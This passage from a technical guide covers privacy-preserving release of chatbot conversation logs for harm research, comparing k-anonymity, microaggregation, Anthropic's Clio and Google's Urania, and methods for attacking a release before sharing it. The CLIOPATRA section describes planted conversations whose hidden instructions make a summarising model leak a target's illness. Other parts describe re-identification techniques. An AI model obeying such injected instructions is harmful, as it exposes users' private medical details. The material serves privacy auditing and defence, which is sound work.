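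Cohen and Nissim (2019) show in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* that a k-anonymous release can help an attacker write a description that fits exactly one person in the data. Some descriptions do this by luck. In a dataset of 365 random people, "born on March 15" fits exactly one of them about 37% of the time. A very specific description would almost never succeed by luck, but a k-anonymous release can make success much more likely. If the release shows that exactly ten people fall within certain narrow ranges, the attacker can add an arbitrary condition that each of them has a one in ten chance of meeting. The combined description then fits exactly one person about 39% of the time. Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents such attacks.

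Cohen (2022) goes further in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* and recovers hidden values. Suppose a program that hides as few values as possible has replaced the ages in two otherwise identical records with "young or old". If both people had been in the same age group, the program would have had no reason to hide their ages, so one must be young and the other old. Cohen proves that this kind of reasoning can undo much of the protection even if the holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier. Using l-diversity or t-closeness doesn't prevent it.

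Cohen also attacked a real release. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform EdX, using k = 5. They had protected several sets of columns separately, and 7.1% of the students were unique when Cohen combined the sets. Using a LinkedIn subscription that cost about $120, Cohen looked for 135 students and identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%. All three had failed to complete a course. They were identifiable even though the release had left out 20.3% of the original students, whom its creators described as outliers and highly active users.

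Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that Cohen's proof applies only to programs that hide the bare minimum, which are rare in practice, and that nobody can reverse an average. They propose defining k-anonymity by its result, so that a method qualifies only if no intruder can link a person to the right record with a probability above 1/k. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* also questions whether Cohen's attack works on ordinary data, because it requires knowledge of how the data are distributed. But it also presents a new attack that doesn't need this knowledge. The new attack exploits how one mode of the anonymisation tool ARX sets its ranges, and in some groups it reduced the number of possible original records by a factor of 7 to 39,000. ARX's developers have since added a warning to the documentation.

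Cohen answers the objection that the examples are artificial by pointing out that even one of them proves that k-anonymity relies on an unstated assumption about the data. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) adds that nobody yet knows which kinds of data are safe from the attack, so a data holder can't check whether the assumption is true.

None of these attacks was designed for averages, and microaggregation avoids the weakness that most of them exploit. This is a reason to prefer averages to ranges, but it does not prove that averages are safe. An intruder who knows that a group contains one extreme score can still estimate that score from the group's average. Cohen's experience with EdX applies to any method, so the holder has to check the groups on all quasi-identifiers together, and check them again after deleting any rows.

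A holder can use different privacy methods for different parts of a release. For the example log, a reasonable plan is to release averaged records with k = 10 and t = 0.1, accept that the pattern of sixty disappears from them, and report its size separately as a noisy count with ε = 1. Differential privacy suits counts and summaries of many chats better than individual records. The holder must not describe the whole release as differentially private, because the guarantee covers only the count and not the averaged records.

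## Group and summarise the conversation text with a language model

Averaged records can show how long the harmful conversations were and when they took place, but not what the chatbot said in them. Text can't be averaged directly. A computer can turn each conversation into a list of numbers and average the lists, but nobody can read the result. Releasing the most typical conversation in each group would publish one real person's words.

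AI companies avoid this problem by having a language model write one short description for each group of similar conversations. In 2024, Anthropic published a detailed account of its system, Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio works

*Clio* describes a process with seven steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
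2. A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It picks a set number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats. (The k in its name is the number of clusters, not the smallest allowed size of a group.)
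4. The system drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads 50 random answers from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it. It then writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description.
6. Another prompt has a model rate each description for privacy, and the system removes those that contain private information.
7. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones.

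Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 model prices, so the example log of a million would have cost about $490. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual answers and none of the cluster descriptions.

The question put to the model in step 1 matters as much as the choice of grouping columns does in microaggregation. If the question is what the user asked for, the sixty conversations in which a chatbot confirmed that someone was spying on the user may scatter among clusters about neighbours, phones and home security. They will probably end up together if the question is whether the chatbot confirmed an implausible belief, and which one. But the holder has to suspect this kind of harm before asking about it.

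This step loses some information whatever the question. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster. When staff compared 200 of the model's answers with the conversations, they judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations, where the model had left out some of the user's requests. It usually kept the more harmful requests, which helps in a safety study.

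### How it differs from microaggregation

Like microaggregation, Clio groups similar records, sets a minimum group size and releases one typical value for each group. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio's privacy protection as loosely based on k-anonymity.

However, nobody can prove that Clio's output is k-anonymous. Anyone can count how many records in a microaggregated table share the same values, but a written description allows no such check, because the model might repeat a detail from only one of the 50 answers. *Clio* acknowledges that formal guarantees are difficult to give for such rich text, so Anthropic relies on testing and several imperfect safeguards. Outside experts failed to re-identify anyone in the data from the company's 2026 pilot, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack on systems of this kind.

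When only a few conversations share a harmful pattern, MDAV adds harmless ones to the group until it reaches the minimum size. Clio uses k-means, which has no minimum size, so it may put twelve similar harmful conversations in a cluster of their own and then delete that cluster.

A one-off case may instead join the nearest large cluster. If that cluster has 250 members, the model has a 20% chance of reading the answer about the one-off case before writing the description. Even then, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the cluster, so it will probably not mention the case.

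Deleting clusters also changes the totals, whereas microaggregation leaves the overall rate of harm in the example log at 1 in 10,000 for any k. If Clio drops clusters containing 40 of the 100 harmful conversations, a researcher who adds up the rest will count only 60. In its pilot, Anthropic merged some small clusters instead of dropping them. Merging keeps the conversations in the count but can put unrelated activities under one description.

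### Evidence that common patterns survive

To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On another 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Anthropic thinks the model's tendency to avoid writing about these subjects made the test data worse, and some of the 18 harmful categories overlapped.

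Each subject had about 1,000 conversations, or roughly 5% of its dataset, so it was 500 times as common as a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Anthropic also gave Clio the list of subjects, so Clio only had to match its clusters to them. When Clio generated its own broad categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered technology problems.

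Staff also checked 183 clusters by hand and found that about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in the cluster Clio had assigned them to. For conversations that the safety systems had flagged, 96% of the cluster names were accurate. The inaccurate names most often described the type of harm too vaguely.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, ran a larger test on real data. They matched Claude conversations to a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks in two ways. For one analysis, a model classified a million conversations individually. For the other, they ran Clio on about 2.8 million conversations and classified only the clusters. They then compared how common each kind of work appeared to be, using clusters of several sizes. The table shows the lowest correlations they found, where 1 would mean perfect agreement:

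| Level of detail | Correlation of shares (Pearson) | Correlation of rankings (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Individual tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The clusters reproduced the broad picture well but the details poorly. Handa and colleagues attribute much of the decline in agreement to the database, because many of its tasks are almost the same. The two samples also came from different periods, and the researchers screened only one of them for relevance to work. But rare harms are fine details, and the two methods agreed least at that level.

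The comparison also can't show how well harmful patterns survive, because the researchers removed conversations flagged as abusive or harmful by Anthropic's safety systems before forming the clusters. They also left out of both analyses any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

### How Anthropic uses Clio for safety

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they turn off the minimum cluster size and the privacy check on descriptions, and a small number of authorised employees can trace a cluster back to the accounts it came from.

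*Clio* reports that this exposed several kinds of coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed that someone was running a spam network. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to take part in sexual role-play. Staff investigated and removed the accounts. Because Clio compares meanings, it caught some abuse that a search for identical text would have missed.

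Staff also looked for unexpected problems after the launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. For the elections, a model first picked out conversations related to US politics, and Clio clustered only those. Most of the election-related activity that staff removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

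A data holder could also use clusters to check its harm labels before preparing a release. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often its safety classifiers had flagged the conversations. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed showed systematic errors in the labels. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

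All these discoveries involved many similar conversations. Anthropic's staff also had more information than outside researchers would have had, because they could see small clusters and read the conversations behind them. Anthropic lists detecting rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, among Clio's fundamental limitations. It adds that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

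### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies for Clio: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

The partnerships began in February. Each group proposed research questions, and Anthropic staff helped turn them into questions that Clio could answer for every conversation. The groups then tested these questions on the public WildChat dataset, where they could check the results against the conversations. After a last chance to revise the questions and a review by Anthropic's legal and privacy teams, Anthropic ran the studies on Claude data. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations.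 They had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft.

Anthropic could review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish what they found.

Before sharing the results, staff read every cluster description. They passed on most descriptions of misuse, except those that explained how to get around Claude's safeguards, and gave a brief reason for each change. The last two columns show how much this affected:

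| Group | Subject | Conversations studied | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people collaborate with AI | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using AI | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | About 250,000 from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

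Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026, and none came from business customers. For METR, Anthropic sampled only users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, and chose a period that included the release of a new model.

These percentages cover only what staff changed by hand, not the clusters that the system had already dropped for being too small, where many rare harms would be. The Oxford percentage of clusters also excludes one question whose results Anthropic withdrew completely because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

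Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude data because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect substitute, and it would be a worse one for rare harms. Its conversations are with older OpenAI models, so faults specific to a new model can't appear in them.

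The findings concerned common behaviour. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, which would be more than 180,000 of its sample. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The pilot showed that outsiders can study ordinary use without reading conversations. It didn't test whether they can find rare harms this way, because none of the groups set out to find one.

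### Labels that overstate harm

In its guidance for the three groups, Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions can make conversations sound worse than they were. Clio's prompts encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly, because the system also has to detect misuse. Legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A cluster's name also tends to reflect its most worrying conversations, so the typical one may be milder.

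For these reasons, Anthropic says researchers can't use the descriptions to make strong claims about how common a harm is. The high accuracy scores from 2024 don't change this because they come from questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic did not validate questions about how Claude behaved or how the user felt, which safety researchers are most likely to ask.

Exaggerated labels do less damage when the aim is to discover new harms, because a false alarm wastes someone's time but a vague label can hide a harm completely. The outside researcher can't tell which alarms are false, so the holder should have authorised staff read a sample of conversations from any suspicious cluster and report how many fit its description.

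### Google's version with differential privacy

Urania, a system developed at Google, groups and summarises conversations with a guarantee of differential privacy. It works in four steps:

1. The system turns the conversations into embeddings, as Clio does, and chooses cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise.
2. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and adds noise to the size of each cluster. If the noisy size is below a threshold, it skips the cluster.
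3. A model reads summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. A model writes a description of the cluster from these keywords alone.

The last model is never given a conversation. Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that it therefore can't reveal private details, even if a user has hidden instructions in a chat telling it to.

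This protection has a high cost. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. For comparison, they built a simplified version of Clio without noise and measured how many of the topics in its summaries also appeared in Urania's. The table gives the total ε of all the steps, including 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list:

| Total ε | Topics covered |
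|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Over the same range, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300 at ε = 5. The noisy algorithm finds fewer usable centres, and some centres are so far from any conversation that their clusters stay empty.

The loss is also uneven. When ε fell from 17 to 14, Urania lost only 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversations, but they couldn't determine which. Small, unusual topics seem the most likely to be left out, because with fewer cluster centres, each one has to represent a wider range of conversations.

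Even the strictest of these settings, ε = 5, gives a weak guarantee. It allows a test with a 5% false positive rate to detect a single conversation up to 99.4% of the time. A real attacker may succeed much less often. When Liu and colleagues tried to detect one sensitive conversation among 100, they scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. But they ran the test only 200 times, so chance could explain the difference between the two scores.

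The guarantee also protects each conversation separately, so it is weaker for frequent users. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

The keyword list causes a different kind of loss, because it can drop a conversation's specific topic. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a specific word like "Russian" may be missing from the list. Language models acting as judges still preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because they were broader. But when a model scored each summary on its own from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4.

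A holder who wants to find known harms can add words such as "surveillance" and "medication" to the list. This uses none of the privacy budget as long as the holder chooses the words without looking at the log. It doesn't help find harms that nobody has thought of.

In the example log, the number of clusters would probably matter more than the noise in the keyword counts. With 3,700 clusters, a million conversations would average 270 per cluster, and the pattern of sixty could make up 22% of one. With 300 clusters, it would make up less than 2% of a typical cluster, and the pattern's keywords would hardly ever be among the most frequent. If the sixty had a cluster of their own and the system counted keywords in all of them, the noise would change a count by less than about 15 in 95% of cases, even at the strictest setting, so a keyword that all sixty shared would still stand out.

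Google has since used Urania on its own data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini, and sorted them into roughly 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. This is far stricter than any setting in the earlier tests, probably in part because the conversations were randomly sampled from much larger traffic, so any given one was unlikely to be included.

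The study identified common uses, such as designing logos and turning photographs into oil paintings. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the model's classifications against the conversations, and the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used. At ε = 0.04, no test with a 5% false positive rate could detect a pattern of sixty conversations more than 55% of the time. That is acceptable for studying popular uses but not for finding rare harms. At ε = 0.05 the limit rises to 95%, though the results on topic coverage suggest that a real system would fall far below it.

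Several other differentially private methods now exist. According to *SHIP* (2026), which proposes one of them, most earlier work on discovering categories handles each attribute separately. With such methods, researchers could learn how common a harm is and how common long conversations are, but not whether the harm occurs mainly in long conversations.

### A minimum of 50 conversations in the example log

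The minimum cluster size determines which patterns the researchers can see. Handa and colleagues required 15 conversations and five accounts per cluster, while Tucker-Ray and colleagues required 50 conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, so 50 conversations is a realistic figure to plan for.

The table applies it to the 100 harmful conversations in the example log. It assumes that the system drops small clusters and that each pattern forms a cluster of its own:

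| | Full log of 1,000,000 | Sample of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of sixty | Visible if at least 50 end up together | Dropped (about 15 cases) |
| Six patterns of five | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ten one-off cases | Dropped | Dropped |
| Surviving share | 60% at best | 0% |

Even in the full log, the pattern of sixty disappears if more than ten of its members end up outside its cluster. If each member has a 90% chance of joining the right cluster, independently of the others, the pattern has a 97% chance of reaching 50. If each has an 80% chance, that falls to 32%.

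Anthropic suggests using a classifier to select the concerning conversations before clustering, which removes most of the harmless ones that could obscure a pattern. But the classifier's mistakes add to those of the clustering. If the classifier has a 90% chance of catching each of the sixty conversations, and each one it catches has a 90% chance of joining the right cluster, the chance that the cluster reaches 50 is only about 40%.

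A cluster can also meet the minimum size but be so mixed that its description may not mention the harmful conversations. If 60 or more harmless conversations join the sixty harmful ones, the harmful ones are no longer a majority. The holder can make clusters narrower by using more of them, but then more will fall below the minimum. With 10,000 clusters, the example log would average 100 conversations per cluster, so a pattern of sixty could dominate one. With 1,000 clusters, the same pattern would make up about 6% of an average cluster. Anthropic does not publish the number it uses, because people could use it to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

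If the same pattern occurred at the same rate in a larger log, the holder would need to sample about 1.04 million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least 50 cases. If a tenth of the cases end up in the wrong cluster, this rises to about 1.15 million, more than four times the size of each sample in the pilot. Even if the minimum were lowered to 15, a sample of 250,000 from the example log would have only slightly better than an even chance of including 15 of the sixty cases, and nearly all of those it included would have to be placed in the same cluster.

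The patterns with only five conversations each disappear at any of these minimums. In a microaggregated table with k = 10, each could at least appear as a group with an average harm label of 0.5. The holder should therefore publish the cluster descriptions with a noisy count of the harmful conversations that none of them cover. In the example log that count would be close to 40, so researchers would know that the descriptions leave out a large part of the harm.

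## Attack the release before sharing it

The holder may now have a table of averaged records, a set of cluster descriptions and a few noisy counts. An intruder will combine these with whatever is on the web. The holder should attack the whole package the same way before sharing it, because nobody can recall a release once others have copied it.

### Write down what the intruder knows and wants

A test result means little unless the holder describes the intruder it applies to. Anthropic published such a description, called a threat model, for the clusters from its 2026 pilot. Its intruder is a competent outsider who has all the published data, knows how the system works, and can use the most capable AI models. This person can search news archives, social media, public records and public chat datasets, and will spend some money on computing.

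An attack can succeed without identifying one specific person. Anthropic would worry much more if someone narrowed a cluster on ending a relationship to twenty real people than if they did the same with a cluster on swimming. It also wants to avoid exposing an organisation's secrets, such as unannounced product plans.

An attack test on a table of averaged records should assume a better-informed intruder than Anthropic's, who knows only what a member of the public could find out. A colleague or partner may also know someone's usual hours and device. Cluster descriptions rarely mention these details, but the table may have columns for them.

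The holder also needs a limit to test against. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a threshold that Ontario's privacy commissioner uses, a re-identification risk of 0.09. With k = 10, an intruder's chance of picking the right record can reach 0.1, so the example log would narrowly fail. It would need k to be at least 12.

### Match released records to the originals

The standard test for a table is record linkage. The holder plays an intruder who has the original quasi-identifiers with names attached. For each original record, the holder finds the nearest released record, then counts the correct matches. Domingo-Ferrer and Torra recommend this test because it works for any method of altering data. Abidi and colleagues also count cases where the correct record is the second nearest.

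If the holder grouped the records on all quasi-identifiers together, the intruder still has to guess among the k members of the nearest group. The expected share of correct matches is therefore

share of records closest to their own group's average / k.

The share of records an intruder matches can't exceed 1/k. In Soria Comas's test of MDAV at k = 30, the intruder matched 3.3%, exactly this limit.

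Suppose the nine numbers from the earlier example (1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 90) are message counts that an intruder could know. The group averages are 1.33, 2.33 and 32.33. Six of the nine records are closest to their own group's average, so we can expect 6/3 = 2 correct matches, or 22%. The 90 is one of those six, but it has pulled its group's average so far from the 3 and the 4 that they are better protected than it is.

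The holder should therefore report the result for harmful conversations separately. If 100 of a million records are harmful, they can change the overall rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the intruder places every one in the right group.

The holder should also repeat the test with different sets of known columns, and with some errors in what the intruder knows. Domingo-Ferrer and Torra show that linkage can work even if the two datasets have no column in common, for example when one contains income tax and the other net income.

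An intruder may learn a person's harm label without finding the correct match, if every plausible match has the same label. Counting only correct matches misses this risk. *CVPL* (2026) measured how often a record had at least one plausible match in the release, whether or not it was correct. In its tests on 10,000 records, this became more common as k grew, even though 1/k fell.

Some attacks use only subtraction to recover a withheld count. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system withholds the high-frustration category because it is too small, but readers can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it leads to a disclosure about someone. With a harm label, though, the withheld category is usually the rare and sensitive one. If a release gave an exact total of 100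 harmful conversations and a table of countries that added up to 99, readers would know that the remaining case came from a country missing from the table. Adding noise to the counts prevents exact subtraction.

### What the intruder gains from knowing the grouping method

According to *New Directions in Anonymization* (2015), the success of record linkage depends heavily on knowing how the holder altered the data. Nin Guerrero tested this for microaggregation in *Contributions to Record Linkage for Disclosure Risk Assessment*.

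One test used data in which each column had been averaged separately. Nin Guerrero carried out the kind of attack that Winkler had only described, in which each known column shortens the list of candidates. The test used k = 50 and compared this attack with ordinary matching by distance:

| Dataset | Columns known | Correct matches by distance | Correct matches using the grouping method |
|---|---|---|---|
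| Census (1,080 records) | 2 | 369 | 379 |
| Census | 5 | 1,047 | 1,069 |
| EIA (4,092 records) | 2 | 469 | 1,012 |
| EIA | 5 | 2,353 | 3,703 |

With five columns, the intruder identified 99% of the census records, although k = 50 suggests a risk of 2%. Knowing the method added little on the census data, and a statistical matching technique that didn't use that knowledge did almost as well on both datasets. Knowing the method mainly lets the intruder be certain of some matches. If only one candidate is left, the intruder knows the match is correct, whereas with ordinary matching the intruder can't tell which matches are right.

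Grouping several columns at a time helps, but not enough. Nin Guerrero split the census columns into blocks of three and ran MDAV on each block with k = 15. Ordinary matching by distance found 22.75% of the records. A tailored attack, which computed one weighted sum per block for both the release and the intruder's data and compared the sums, found 60.03%. On the EIA data the rise was smaller, from 11.33% to 20.53%.

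Nin, Herranz and Torra (2008), in *On the disclosure risk of multivariate microaggregation*, conclude from such results that microaggregation is riskier than people had believed. Much of this risk comes from dividing the columns into blocks. If the holder had grouped all the columns together, no attack of this kind could have had a success rate above 1/15, or 6.7%. According to *Privacy by design in big data* (2015), attacks that use short lists of candidates are also less effective against heuristics that group several columns together, such as MDAV.

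A holder who groups all quasi-identifiers together can therefore publish the method, which researchers need in order to interpret the data. If the holder averaged any columns separately or in blocks, the test should include an attack that uses knowledge of the method.

### Plant secrets and look for them in the output

To test cluster descriptions for leaks, the holder can plant invented secrets in a copy of the log, run the copy through the whole process and search the descriptions for those secrets. Record linkage doesn't work on the descriptions, because they have no columns to compare.

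*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted secrets, such as email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases, in about 60% of them. The conversations formed 54 clusters, 52 of which contained secrets. The summaries of 50 of those 52 clusters leaked at least one secret when they quoted examples from the conversations. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted secrets (2.8%) leaked, because each summary quoted very little. A log holder who reported only the 2.8% would not reveal that nearly every summary had leaked a secret.

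Mehta then dropped all clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed any text that looked like an email address, a phone number or a similar identifier. The search then found no leaks, but the filter included patterns written to catch the planted secrets, and Mehta did not test the two measures separately. The search also matched only exact copies, so it would have missed a description such as "a vet in a small fishing town who keeps bees", even if only one person fits it.

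These measures reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters held only 7% of the planted secrets, so they probably had only around ten conversations each. In a real log, rare harms would be in clusters this small.

The holder already needs a copy of the logs with planted harm patterns to test whether researchers can find new harms, and can plant the secrets in the same copy. The output should show the harms but none of the secrets. Some of the secrets should be descriptions of a person instead of fixed strings. If the holder plants 300 secrets and none leaks, the true leak rate is below about 1% by the rule of three.

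### When an intruder plants the conversations

Intruders can plant conversations too. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack on a system like Clio, which groups conversations and has a model describe each group. The intruder knows a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the user's illness.

The intruder creates accounts and writes conversations that resemble what the target probably wrote. These conversations also contain hidden instructions that make the summarising model include medical details. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the intruder plants 49 such conversations. The system publishes the cluster only if the target's conversation joins it, so an intruder who sees the cluster knows that the target's conversation is in it.

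The researchers tested this on their own version of Clio. They invented 100 patients and added one patient's conversation at a time to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. With Claude models running the system, the attack found the right disease for 39% of the patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone. With Qwen models, it was right for 81%. When the intruder answered only if a description revealed a disease, every answer was correct.

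A better-informed intruder does better, but a larger dataset makes the attack harder. In another test, the intruder knew five symptoms, and Claude models again ran the system:

| Conversations in the dataset | Guessing alone | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 52% |

The average gain at 100,000 conversations is small, but the attack still exposed two patients, and the intruder would know which two.

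Clio's privacy check did not catch these leaks. The researchers had models use Clio's scale to rate 205 cluster descriptions that had revealed a patient's disease. The models rated none of them unacceptable and gave more than half the best possible rating, partly because the descriptions contained no names. A person might notice that a description mentions one patient's age and gender, so the researchers also tried a version of the attack that replaced these with a number only the intruder would recognise. This version worked about equally well.

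Differential privacy did better. The attack succeeded 44% to 48% of the time against Google's system Urania at ε = 25, which is no better than guessing, but up to 83% of the time at ε = 50. The formal guarantee is extremely weak even at ε = 25, so the protection there came from how the system works in practice. This may be partly because Urania adds noise to the cluster sizes, so a cluster's appearance no longer proves that the target joined it.

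Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, notes in *Research highlight* that experts have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to intruders who can add data. The original Clio paper did not consider this kind of attack. He also suggested that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice because Anthropic wasn't sharing its data publicly, but Anthropic has since published the clusters from its pilot.

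### Would planted conversations work on a real release?

Anthropic considers such an attack possible, but far too difficult for what an intruder would gain. It announces the sampling period only after a study, so the intruder doesn't know when to plant conversations or which question the researchers will ask. The planted conversations must also be picked in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and pass automated and human review.

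*CLIOPATRA* undermines the argument about automated review and weakens the one about human review. Random sampling is a much stronger defence. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or 0.25%. An intruder would have to plant about 19,600 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Even then, the sample would contain exactly 49 of them only about 6% of the time and the target's conversation only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of both is about 1 in 7,000. *CLIOPATRA* points out that an intruder can plant more copies and wait for a lucky draw, but at these odds an attack on a particular person would be unlikely to succeed.

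But a release designed to show rare harms loses much of this protection. To keep small patterns, the holder may use the full log instead of a sample. If a classifier first selects the concerning conversations, the remaining dataset may be small, and the attack works best on small datasets. The planted conversations would also have to trigger the classifier, but an intruder looking for sensitive conversations may be writing that kind of text anyway. If the holder publishes regularly and uses the same questions each time, an intruder could also predict the timing and the questions.

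A holder who takes these steps should try the attack on a copy of the log. Removing near-identical conversations helps, but an intruder can reword them. Adding noise to each cluster's size before applying the minimum is harder to get around.

### Search for people with a language model

Any transcript or quotation in the release needs a separate test, because a language model with web search may identify its author. Lermen and colleagues removed the names and links from the profiles of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, then asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per attempt. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so the rate for more cautious users would probably be lower.

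A larger pool of candidates protected people surprisingly little. In a related test, the researchers tried to match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, using settings that kept 90% of their answers correct. When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, the share of matching accounts they found fell only from 68% to 55%.

The amount of text matters more. The researchers also split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. They succeeded for 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, and for 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. A release that links all of a user's conversations is therefore much riskier than one that keeps them separate.

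Three teams have tried to identify the scientists in the interviews that Anthropic published in 2025. Li and *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) each report six matches, and nobody knows how much the two sets overlap. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews and judged nine matches correct. All three counts rely on the researchers' own judgement.

Li found a seventh interview that seemed to describe a paper still under review. The model could not find the paper, but found earlier work, apparently by the same team. Once the paper comes out, the scientist may be easy to identify, so an unchanged transcript that passes the test today can fail it a year later.

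When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson says the company follows rigorous procedures in research where people expect anonymity. Holders of deployment logs can rely on consent only if their users have agreed to publication.

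*Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes an automated re-identification test for text. A language model extracts clues from each document and ranks the people in a database by how well they fit. The test produces a shortlist that contains the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has fewer than k people, the holder withholds the document or removes more details. This applies k-anonymity to text and shares its drawback, because the most unusual conversations have the shortest lists and the holder would withhold them first.

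Rewriting the text can also damage the evidence. Wen and Li describe a tool that changes a text so that an attacker infers false attributes of the writer. In a study of self-harm, this could make a teenager look like an adult, and researchers would draw the wrong conclusion about who needs protection.

### Hire outside attackers

Holders tend to test the attacks they have already thought of, so they should also pay outsiders to attack the release. Anthropic did this for its pilot because it hopes to give more researchers access. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London its threat model and the clusters it planned to publish. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more.

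The team did not re-identify any user or find any violation of the threat model, but it linked with high confidence one cluster to a popular open-source project. Many unrelated people had used the software, and the cluster description included some of its distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, because the team could not connect the project to any identifiable person, small group or organisation. It thinks a company's private tool is very unlikely to show up this way, since many unrelated users would have to use it and the pilot included no business customers.

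The audit is good evidence that two weeks of skilled work on those clusters would not expose a user. It doesn't contradict *CLIOPATRA*, because the Imperial team attacked finished clusters and could not plant conversations beforehand. Anthropic also wrote the threat model that defined success.

A failed attack is more informative if the holder knows how many people the attackers could have found. The holder could ask volunteers for permission to include their conversations and to give the attackers their names, mixed with the names of people who aren't in the data. If the attackers identify none of 30 volunteers, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300, the limit falls to about 1%.

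### What a higher minimum does to rare harms

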